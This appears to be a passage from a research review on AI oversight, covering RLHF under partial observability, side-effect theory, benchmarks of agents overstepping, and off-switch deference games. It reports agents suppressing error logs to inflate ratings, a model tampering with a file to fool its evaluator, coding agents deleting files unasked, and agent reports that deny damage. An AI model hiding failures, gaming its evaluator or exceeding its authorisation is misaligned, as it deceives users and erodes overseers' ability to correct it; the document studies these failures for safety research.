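Suppose the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and suppressed the error message, for a total of −4 − *r*. Let *h* be the probability that the user assigns to a hidden failure.

With *r* = 1 and *h* = 0.5, the user values the quiet log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 and a log that shows a failure at −4. If β = 1, she prefers the quiet log about 88% of the time. If she knew that it hid a failure, she would prefer it only 27% of the time.

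The table gives the average values of the agent's three options when CUDA has an even chance of working.

| After installing the drivers | True value | Judged value if *h* = 0.5 | Judged value if *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The user is best off if the agent tries CUDA and logs any errors. At *h* = 0.5, RLHF instead produces an agent that suppresses errors. This is deceptive inflation, because she overestimates that agent's work by 1.5 on average but would have judged the logging policy exactly right. At *h* = 0.9, she is suspicious enough that RLHF picks the logging policy.

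To find where the behaviour switches, let *p* be the chance that CUDA installs successfully. Suppressing errors beats logging them in judged value by

(1 − *p*) × [5 − *h*(5 + *r*)]

This is positive whenever *h* < 5/(5 + *r*). With *r* = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so a user who thinks there is an 80% chance that a quiet log means a hidden failure still trains the agent to hide failures. If she dislikes hidden failures much more (*r* = 20), the threshold falls to 20%.

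More suspicion does not always help. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of working, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a value of 1. But no value of *h* makes RLHF select stopping, because hiding errors always has a higher judged value. When a CUDA attempt with hidden errors fails, it leaves the same log as stopping, and occasionally the attempt visibly succeeds. At *h* = 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. At *h* = 0.9, it selects a CUDA attempt with full logging, which has a true value of −2.5. This is overjustification. The agent makes an attempt that will probably fail, because otherwise the user would suspect it of having hidden a failure.

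The user's level of trust can also cause either failure. In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the agent had skipped it. Success is worth 5 and failure is worth −1. The agent can also print a long log that proves success, but the clutter subtracts 1. With an even chance of success, the quiet installation is best and worth 2 on average. If the user is 90% sure that a quiet log means success, RLHF produces an agent that skips NumPy, since doing nothing appears to be worth 4.5. If she is only 10% sure, it produces an agent that installs NumPy and prints the long log, which is worth 1.5 on average.

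The formal definition of overjustification is broader than its name suggests. It also covers an agent that skips installing NumPy, even though that agent has not justified anything. The user slightly underestimates a quiet success, and there is no quiet success for her to underestimate if the agent never installs NumPy.

Lang and colleagues also trained agents on both tasks in simulation, with a formula in place of the user. The agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA task, and with four exceptions in the NumPy task. These simulations check the algebra, but not whether the formula matches how real users form beliefs or make choices.

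### No wish to deceive is needed

The derivation applies regardless of what the agent wants or whether it knows what the user believes. Training strengthens whatever earns high ratings, and hiding errors earns higher ratings than showing them. Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" for behaviour that systematically creates false beliefs in pursuit of some other result, so the word covers more than deliberate concealment. The installation agent could do the same harm whether it sincerely believed that its user liked short logs or knew that she was being misled.

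The harm depends on the user's beliefs lagging behind the agent's policy. Lang and colleagues prove that if she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, judged and true value would be equal on average. A user who knew that her agent suppresses every error would read a log with no errors as a failure, so the suppression would no longer mislead her. Greater capability probably makes this lag worse, because a very capable agent may find tricks that the user doesn't know exist and so can't suspect, while a weak agent that never discovers how to suppress errors will log them.

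The shop owner also can't always solve the problem by changing how she rates. Suppose her assistant can order durable pans, cheap pans that look the same on delivery, or none. The durable pans are the best choice, but their supplier occasionally fails to deliver. If she rates a delivery of pans above an empty shelf, the assistant learns to buy the cheap ones, because they always arrive. If she rates the empty shelf higher, it learns to order nothing. Lang and colleagues give an abstract example with this structure, in which no consistent ranking of what the human sees leads RLHF to the best option.

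### When ratings can reveal what the principal values

So far the algorithm has wrongly assumed that the principal sees everything. Suppose instead that it has an exact model of what she sees and what she believes as a result. Her choices then determine, up to a constant, the value she expects from each log, and the algorithm has to infer the true value of each run from these expected values.

It can do so only if no other set of values would have produced the same ratings. Let *D*(*s*) be a change to the value of each run. Her ratings stay the same if the change averages to zero under her beliefs for every log:

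Σ *B*(*s* | *o*) × *D*(*s*) = 0 for every *o*

*D* must also come from changes to the values of individual states, because the model computes a run's value from these. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such *D* the ambiguity. They prove that even unlimited ratings leave exactly the possibilities *G* + *D* plus a constant. The ratings determine what she values if the only such *D* is zero, which is always true in the ordinary case where she sees everything.

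In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and it is worth 11 either way. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, her ratings determine only their average value, 11. Her ratings would be the same if the installation were worth 111 with suppression and −89 without it. An algorithm that settled on those values would train the agent to suppress errors, despite having a perfect model of what she can see.

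The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. Skipping NumPy and installing it quietly produce the same log, but the algorithm can compute the value of skipping from other logs that have only one explanation. Suppose the user rates doing nothing at 0, a failed NumPy installation without Python at −1, and Python followed by a failed NumPy installation at 0. The failure lowers the rating by 1, so Python alone must be worth 1. If she is 90% sure that the quiet log means NumPy was installed rather than skipped, and she rates that log at 5.5, a quiet success must be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6. The algorithm can now have the agent install NumPy quietly.

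This calculation works only if the value of a run is the sum of the values of its parts. It would fail for a principal who minds a failure more after a success than before it. Timing can also help to distinguish states that look alike. In an example from Lang and colleagues, two hidden states tend to last for different lengths of time before the user sees something informative, and this difference is enough to recover how she values each.

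In four simulated settings, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with an algorithm that was given the user's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the better-informed algorithm found it in three settings. They attribute one of those successes, in the CUDA task, to luck, since some ambiguity remained. They also describe a case where ordinary RLHF gets the right answer and the better-informed algorithm may not. If two mediocre options look the same, ordinary RLHF rates them as equally mediocre, but the other algorithm can rate one very high and the other very low.

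Using this in practice would require a model of what each person believes after each observation. If there is no ambiguity, the model need not be perfect, because a small enough error about a person's beliefs leads to only a small error about their values. But people differ, and nobody holds a probability for every possible history of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest two ways around this. Developers could inspect some runs fully and use easier partial views for the rest, or the user could ask the AI what happened. However, getting an AI to report everything relevant that it knows is itself an unsolved problem.

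### Weaker assumptions, and evidence from trained systems

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about a few features that a person cares about. In one example, a child called Alice rates stories, and four features matter to her. The algorithm knows how strongly she thinks each feature is present in each story, so it can work out from her ratings of four suitably varied stories that she likes non-linear storytelling (+2) and scariness (+1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

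The general condition is that the combinations of features she believes she has seen must be varied enough that adding and subtracting them can produce every combination that can really occur. Because values no longer have to attach to individual states, the method can represent a wider range of preferences, but it still requires knowing which features she cares about. Lang and Forré relax this requirement too, by proving that a different list of features works if it can reproduce both her values and her feedback. Such a list may leave more ambiguity, and it gives the right answer only if her feedback is varied enough to remove all of that ambiguity.

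This work is theoretical, but the errors it describes have occurred in real training. Lang and Forré recall a 2017 experiment at OpenAI in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so people rewarded a grasp that hadn't happened. If the algorithm had accounted for what people believed, it could have attributed their approval to grasping the ball.

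Experiments with language models also provide evidence. Lang and Forré cite work by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which a model altered a file undetected, causing its automated evaluator to wrongly treat a checklist as complete. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that people short of time or expertise overrated the work of models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often the language model Llama-3-8b made explicitly positive claims that the facts did not support. RLHF raised the rate from 11.8% to 67.9% where the truth was negative, and from 20.9% to 84.5% where it was unknown.

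One would expect that pattern if training rewards claims for sounding good, but these figures alone don't show that the raters' limited view caused the increase. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of the same model on ratings from people who saw different amounts of the outcome, then checking whether behaviour switches where the theory predicts. One way to vary what people see is to collect some ratings later, once the outcome is known.

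### A principal who sees everything but cannot understand it

The original model leaves out several things that matter for an assistant. It has only one principal, whose values never change. The AI sees everything, although a real assistant often knows less than its principal about her own business. The AI also can't tell her anything directly, because her observations depend only on the state of the world, whereas a real assistant managing her savings could send her a cheerful report whatever the balance was. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) uses a more general model in which the human and the AI both act and have their own observations, and the AI's actions can directly affect what the human sees. A related model, the partially observable off-switch game, lets the human decide whether to shut the AI down.

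The most important omission for very capable AI is that people can form mistaken beliefs for reasons other than limited observation. A person can read every line of a program and still miss its flaw. The original model could represent her uncertainty about what the program does, but its examples all involve missing information. The later model handles this case directly by separating the features a piece of work has from the features she thinks it has.

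In Lang and Forré's example, a person rates four blocks of code that she can read in full. One contains a security vulnerability, but she doesn't notice a vulnerability in any of them. Her ratings are therefore the same however much she dislikes vulnerabilities, and an algorithm that infers her values from those ratings could even infer that she likes vulnerabilities.

Adding one block with a vulnerability that she does notice solves the problem. Suppose she values working code at 2 and a vulnerability at −10. She rates the block with the unnoticed vulnerability at 2 and an otherwise identical block with a noticed one at −8. An algorithm that has data on what she noticed can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 to her and correct the first block's value to −8. Ordinary RLHF would treat both ratings as accurate and favour code whose vulnerabilities she misses.

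The correction works only if the algorithm can recognise flaws that the principal misses. Researchers can give it this knowledge by planting flaws themselves, but for work beyond any human expert, the knowledge would have to come from an AI. Lang and Forré propose building the model of a person's beliefs from the internal representations of a large pretrained AI, which may already contain the features people care about. They present this as preliminary and leave testing it to future work.

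Knowing what a person missed also doesn't help if none of her ratings reflect how much she values it. The shop owner has never had to weigh a lower price against a neighbour's livelihood, so more ratings of the same kind won't show how much the potter matters to her.

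## Models and tests of side effects the principal does not monitor

The shop owner's ratings never show how much the potter matters to her, so an assistant that learns from them will pursue an objective that leaves him out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) showed in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under fairly general conditions, the loss from such an omission has no limit if the AI keeps optimising.

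### The omitted-attribute theorem

In the model, a state of the world *s* consists of *L* attributes, and the principal's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each of them. The attributes draw on a shared resource, such as money or attention, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI receives a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and increases it as far as the resource allows.

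If this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher.

Reaching the floor need not be bad for the principal if the floor is high. The main theorem shows when it can be bad, assuming that for every *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* to her is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy that rises with the attributes it mentions and any *u*, however low, full optimisation leaves her with utility of at most *u* if the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. Conversely, without compactness, an AI can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while repeatedly returning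 to states above a fixed level of utility.

A two-attribute example shows how this works. Let *x* be what the assistant saves on suppliers and *y* the health of the local businesses that supply the shop, measured so that *U* = *x* + *y*. The first savings cost the suppliers little and later ones cost them a lot:

*y* ≤ 9 − *x*²/4, with *x* ≥ 0

The owner's instructions mention only *x*.

| Savings *x* | Suppliers' health *y* | Value to the owner |
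|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | −16 | −6 |

She gains until savings reach 2, is back where she started at 4, and is worse off than at the start beyond that. Her accounts record only *x*, which improves in every row. If the suppliers' health cannot fall below 8, the assistant stops at the best possible state. If it can fall to −16, she ends up at −6, and a lower limit would allow a larger loss.

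Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in the objective because the others are hard to measure. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers include.

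The theorem assumes an AI that never stops. An assistant that places one order a week may never get past the second row of the table, but a more capable one would move through the rows faster. Small errors other than omission can also do a lot of harm. In a model from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an objective gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone, which has no value in itself. The AI stays on the stepping stone forever, because going on to the real goal would mean a long wait before it could get any more reward.

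### Which remedies need the principal to notice

One remedy is for the AI to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, whether or not the principal is watching. In the example, the assistant could not save anything, because every saving would hurt the suppliers. If the suppliers had started at 5 because of waste that helped nobody, the assistant could save 4 without hurting them. But the assistant has to know what to hold constant, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard when the unmentioned attributes are numerous and unknown.

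Their other remedy is for the principal to inspect the state at regular intervals, then change the objective or switch the AI off. This achieves nothing against the worst possible AI, which might destroy something precious for a tiny gain before her first inspection. They therefore assume an efficient AI, which sacrifices an unmentioned attribute only as much as it must to raise a mentioned one. If she always tells such an AI to raise the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and it moves slowly enough between inspections, every step makes her better off. In the example, she should ask for savings until *x* reaches 2 and then stop. She has to see what is happening to her suppliers to know when to stop.

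Combining the two remedies leads to the best state, but the principal still has to compare the attributes at each step. Only the first remedy works for a loss she never notices.

### Three technical responses

Much of the early technical work on side effects tried to protect things that nobody had mentioned. One approach penalises an AI for making states of the world harder to reach. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), the reachability of a state is γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps the AI needs to get there and γ is a number slightly below 1. The penalty measures how much reachability the AI has lost compared with doing nothing. If γ = 0.9 and a robot moves a chair that it could put back in three steps, the original arrangement has a reachability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, a loss of 0.27. If the robot breaks a vase, the loss is 1, because it can never return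 to a room with an intact vase. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals. If one of those goals were to fill the vase with flowers, the robot would be penalised for breaking it because it could no longer do so.

Neither penalty needs a list of what people value, but somebody has to decide what a state includes or which other goals to use. If the state includes only what is inside the shop, the assistant receives no penalty for closing the potter's workshop. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains that these measures have been limited to simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require an AI that can observe the state.

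Another approach uses the fact that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes an algorithm that considers what people might have done in the past and infers which preferences would have produced the present state. Suppose a vase still stands in a narrow hallway that its owner has walked through twenty times. If she didn't care about it, she would have had a 10% chance of knocking it over each time, so it would have survived with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. If she did care, it would almost certainly have survived. A robot that began with even odds should now be about 89% sure that she cares.

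This works even if she never complains, and unlike a blanket penalty, it allows changes she would welcome. But the original algorithm only infers weights for features that a designer lists, and it learns only about things that people's actions have affected. Those actions can also be ambiguous. Years of orders from the potter might mean that the owner values him, or that nobody had offered her a cheaper bowl.

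In a third approach, the AI treats a feature as off limits until its principal says otherwise, and asks only about features that a better plan would change. If it may ask one question, and switching suppliers would save $500 while switching packaging would save $200, it might ask about suppliers. The owner doesn't have to discover the change herself, but someone must still list the features, and her answer depends on how the question describes them. She would probably say yes to "May I change suppliers?" but not to "May I take away the potter's largest order?", even though both questions describe the same change.

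### Tests of agents that do more than the user asked

Language models made a hand-written list seem less necessary, because a model trained on much of what people have written has already learned that people dislike broken vases. Recent tests measure whether AI agents act on what they have learned.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised, and a program flags any other change the model makes. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint, and four of the models also added a comment to an internal ticket about the same problem.

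The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as successful. The second figure is misleading because it includes ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two such emails. These tasks have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as a success, and they account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with an unauthorised change. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

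The test had no users, so only the program checked the changes. It measured whether changes were permitted rather than whether they were harmful, and some users might have welcomed the extra comment. Three people judged 106 possible changes and reached a clear majority on 78. Their majority view matched the program's judgment on 72 of those.

Coding agents can do more damage because they can delete files. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran four such products about 7,500 times on 500 ordinary jobs, with permission checks switched off. In one example, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing junk and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products deleted that file. The folder looks tidy afterwards, so a user would probably notice the loss only when somebody needed the passwords. The researchers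 detected the deletion by logging the agents' actions and comparing the files before and after.

Agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model inside it. In a smaller set of 76 jobs, one combination of product and model never overstepped when the instructions said what it could touch, but did so in 17.1% of runs when they didn't. The difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points when Qu and colleagues also varied several other features of the jobs. Even if the larger difference is right, the shop owner could not have protected the potter this way, because she would have had to think of him first.

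The product seemed to matter more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code but only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. However, a follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found the highest rate, 57.2%, in OpenHands with a different model. That test counted unrequested file changes more broadly and steered its 10,000 runs towards the situations that most often caused trouble. Its overall rate of 19.51% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the test does cast doubt on the idea that one product is reliably safe.

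Getting agents to ask first has been difficult. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* were instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but acted without asking in 38.8% of runs with such requests. For three models, a stricter instruction to confirm risky changes cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but their task completion rate fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that after training on examples of what not to do, no version of the agent could, in new tasks, ask which contact the user meant.

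A user could also learn about a side effect from the agent's report afterwards. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), agents caused damage in 739 trials. They wrote no report in 123 of these, nearly always because they ran out of turns. Of the 616 reports they wrote, at least 26 (about 4%) missed or denied the change. Most of the others named what had changed, so an attentive user would have had a good chance of catching the error. However, a database agent can easily tell which table it dropped. The shop assistant could report the new supplier just as accurately and still leave out how the change affected the potter.

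### Delegation regret

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied people who did notice what an agent had done. Twenty computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks and rated it after each on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers call it "delegation regret" when a user accepts that the agent did a task competently but regrets that it acted without permission.

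Regret was strongest when the agent emailed a professor. All 20 students objected that it had sent the message without checking with them, and their ratings of how much they wanted the agent to ask first averaged 4.65, far higher than for any other task. But this is a weak example of a side effect because the task was to draft *and send* the email. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have paused. The task also had the lowest success rating, 3.70, so some students may simply have disliked the email.

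The scheduling task is a better example, because the agent produced a useful two-day plan, which students rated 4.30 for success, but also saved a file that nobody had requested. Eight of the 20 students mentioned being surprised by this. The other 12 may have missed the file or not minded it. The file was also unusually easy to notice, because a window beside the chat showed the agent's file operations as they happened. Pochampally and colleagues tested only one agent. They also gave everyone the tasks in the same order, so the differences between tasks could partly reflect practice or novelty.

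*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegating work to AI agents, includes a category for agents that expand a task beyond what the user requested or authorised. The unrequested file would also fit this category.

### Whether better common sense solves the problem

There is good evidence that training can reduce side effects people would recognise as bad. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) examined four models that had already had safety training but still scored poorly when they acted as agents on ordinary requests. Further safety training greatly improved their scores, and 84% of the gain remained after later training for helpfulness. The models in *Task Success Is Not Enough* completed similar shares of their tasks, but their rates of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, so completing the tasks didn't require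 the extra changes. Several of these models are out of date, and newer ones may do better.

These studies do not show what happens to side effects that people overlook. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only boundaries someone can list before the run, and the office test has the same limit. The safety training study used a language model as its judge, which can only penalise harms it recognises. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on all three and still cause an overlooked harm, such as the closure of the potter's workshop.

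Suppose an assistant causes 100 harmful side effects a year, 80 obvious and 20 obscure. Its principal notices 60 of the obvious ones and one of the obscure ones, so 39 go undetected. The assistant then gains better common sense and causes only eight obvious side effects a year, but still causes 20 obscure ones. She notices six of the obvious ones and one of the obscure ones, so 21 of the 28 go undetected. She is better off, but her detection rate has fallen from 61% to 25%. If she then gives the assistant twice as much work because it has improved, 42 side effects a year go undetected, more than the original 39.

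The assumption that common sense does nothing about obscure effects is pessimistic. A more capable assistant might work out from public accounts that the potter depends on the shop, something the owner never thought to check. It would then know about a harm that she would miss, but it might still not realise that she cares about it. General common sense is less help in working out whether she cares, because sensible people differ about how much a shop owner owes her suppliers.

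To find out how many obscure effects remain, researchers would have to look for harms that nobody listed in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends a separate review of the agent's actions for unrequested effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, because a scoring guide written beforehand cannot cover everything. This review would find the switch to the wholesaler but not the closure of the workshop, which was not part of what the assistant did on screen.

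## Formal models of when an AI should defer to a less informed human

The shop owner would probably have agreed if the assistant had asked before switching to the wholesaler. Researchers have built several mathematical models of when an AI should leave such a decision to its principal. In the simplest model, the principal always judges correctly, so the AI loses nothing by asking. But when the AI knows things the principal doesn't, asking can make the outcome worse.

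### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that tries to do what is best for its principal but is unsure what she wants. The AI is considering an action worth *U* to her, and only she knows *U*. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the AI off.

| The AI's choice | She presses the off switch | She lets it go ahead |
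|---|---|---|
| Wait for her decision | 0 | *U* |
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the assistant is thinking of changing the shop's packaging supplier. It believes there is a 60% chance the change would gain the owner $100 and a 40% chance it would cost her $100. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = $20 on average. If the assistant waits for the owner to decide and she decides correctly, she gains $100 in the good case and loses nothing in the bad one, for an average of $60. Even if the assistant is 99% sure the change is good, waiting is worth $99 and acting only $98.

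Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the principal approves exactly those actions that benefit her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could either help or harm her. Waiting helps because her decision depends on *U*. If a power cut were as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, the AI would gain nothing by waiting to see whether one happened.

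In the model, the owner's answer costs nothing. If answering took more than a dollar's worth of her time, an assistant that was 99% sure should act without asking.

The model also assumes that she judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the value of waiting for any pattern of human error. Let *p* be the chance that the action is good, *g* the chance that she approves it if it is good, and *r* the chance that she stops it if it is bad. Then

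value of waiting = *p* × *g* × (average gain) − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × (average loss)

If the owner judges both good and bad changes correctly 80% of the time, waiting is worth 48 − 8 = $40, still twice as much as acting. If she is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 36 − 16 = $20, the same as acting. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an AI that is inclined to act should wait only if the owner is more likely to be right than it is. The assistant that took five months of silence as approval became 99.7% sure that it was right, so by this rule it would ask only an owner who was right more than 99.7% of the time.

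Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar trade-off for an AI whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × *k* − |μ| × *c*

Here *k* is the average rate at which her chance of approving an action rises with its value to her, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. The AI gains more by waiting when it is more uncertain, but the more strongly it favours one option, the more it expects to lose when she overrules it for no good reason.

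### An AI that knows something its principal does not

A principal who reasons perfectly can still decide wrongly if she sees only part of the situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models this case with an AI that shares the principal's goals and also has only a partial view.

In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows whether it is legacy code for 1.0 or modern code for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The AI can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or drop the task. Dropping the task is worth 0, and the table gives the value of running the code.

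| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. These answers are right for modern code, but she refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

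The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When the code is legacy, the expected payoff is 1 from acting and −0.5 from asking. This policy has an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the AI and the human can achieve without sending each other messages. They still make one mistake, running legacy code on version 2.0, but always asking leads to two.

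When the AI asks and the user refuses code that would have worked, she is also unlikely to discover her mistake, because nothing happens on her computer.

Garber and colleagues prove two general results about who should decide:

- If the AI's observations add nothing to what the principal's observations already reveal about the situation, there is an optimal strategy in which the AI always defers.
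- If the principal's observations add nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal strategy in which the AI never defers.

Neither the AI nor the principal has to know everything. But the second result is hard to apply to an AI acting for a person, because the principal's observations include her own preferences. The assistant may know far more than the shop owner about suppliers, tax and shipping, but the result does not justify never asking her as long as she knows something relevant about her own wishes that the assistant doesn't.

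### Better information and less deference

Garber and colleagues give an example in which the AI does not defer more as its principal learns more. The user now has one of three versions, the code is one of two types, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| User's system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI should always ask. She refuses on both older versions and agrees on 2.0, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0. Her answers are then always right for code B but wrong on both older versions for code A. The AI should therefore run code A without asking, which raises the average to 4/3.

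An AI that knows less may also defer less. In another example, an AI can fix bugs for a programmer who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. For code with few, some or many bugs, its help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice but −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. If the AI can tell the three cases apart, it should ask before helping unless there are many bugs, because then its help benefits either programmer. If it can't tell some bugs from many, it should ask only when there are few. If it asked in the other cases too, an expert who can't see the number of bugs would refuse, which avoids a loss of 1 with some bugs but gives up a gain of 2 with many.

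Better information never lowers the best result the AI and the principal can achieve together, so although the AI defers less in the first example, the outcome is better. This assumes that the principal understands what a question implies. In the file-deletion example, a user who knows the AI's strategy can infer from being asked that the code is modern. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes the same effect. If an AI asks in only one kind of case, the principal can infer from the question which kind she is facing, but she learns nothing from it if the AI asks in every case.

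Real users may not consider what an AI's question implies, and Garber and colleagues show that extra information can make such a principal worse off. In their example, she approves a doubtful action when she knows little, which works out well because the AI has already dropped the worst cases. When she learns more, she sees that the action is bad on average and refuses it, and the average result falls from 1/2 to 1/3. An honest AI serving such a principal would have a reason to keep her less informed.

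If the AI can tell its principal everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In the first file-deletion example, it only has to say which code it has, and the average rises to 2. Limited communication has less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games the AI defers less when it can send more messages, though still too few to describe everything it sees. In other games, it defers less when the principal can send fewer messages. In one of these, when the principal can send one yes-or-no message, the AI asks her in 40% of cases. When she can send none, it asks her in 20% of cases and switches itself off in the rest.

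Garber and colleagues built these examples to prove that such effects are possible, and leave open how often the effects occur in practice. Their model has only one round. They also show that finding the best strategy can be computationally intractable, so a real user and AI might well fail to find it.

In the simpler case of the potter, the owner approves any switch that saves money, so she approves every good switch (*g* = 1) and stops no bad ones (*r* = 0). With the packaging figures, asking her would therefore be worth 60 − 40 = $20, the same as not asking.

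### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act on its own ("play") or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can replace the AI's action or shut it down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. If the AI plays, its action goes ahead even if the human chose to oversee.

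Their main guarantee is that if the AI benefits from switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch does not make the human worse off. This requires the game to be a "Markov potential game", in which a single function, Φ, captures how each side's choices affect its own payoff:

AI's value = Φ(both strategies) + *D*₁(human's strategy)

human's value = Φ(both strategies) + *D*₂(AI's strategy)

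Suppose the AI gains by switching from asking to playing while the human's strategy stays the same. *D*₁ then doesn't change, so the whole gain must come from Φ. The human's value rises by the same amount, plus any change in *D*₂. Overman and Bayati's ask-burden assumption is that *D*₂ does not fall when the AI asks less. A principal who values being consulted for its own sake could violate this assumption, and some of the students who wanted their agent to check before it emailed a professor might too.

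The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. The guarantee is then trivial, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because anything that benefits one benefits the other equally. But an AI that has misread its principal is pursuing a different reward from hers. For this case, they give a weaker guarantee. Suppose each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the AI benefits from switching to playing, the switch can reduce the human's total reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = $1 and γ = 0.99, that limit is $400, so even a small misreading leaves room for a substantial loss.

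A second guarantee concerns safety. The shared reward now penalises unsafe actions and adds a small penalty for asking and overseeing. If the human and the assistant can avoid unsafe actions entirely, they have a safe joint strategy that uses the least possible oversight, and neither can reduce its own penalty further without giving up safety. The guarantee requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. If nobody lists losing the potter's largest order as unsafe, the assistant can switch suppliers without asking and still satisfy the theorem.

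Overman and Bayati tested the idea on a simulated grid, where an AI had learned an efficient route before lava appeared on it. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and corrected the AI by choosing a random safe step. After training, the AI reached the goal without entering the lava. An overseer much less capable than the AI can therefore still be useful if it can recognise the danger.

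The researchers also trained two language models, one as the AI and one as the human, on office and household tasks with incomplete instructions, such as placing a first trade without saying what to buy. The AI learned to ask at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones. But the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance and built penalties for them into the training. The experiment shows that two models can learn when to consult each other about known risks, but it does not show whether they would notice a risk that nobody had marked.

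### Reasons to defer anyway

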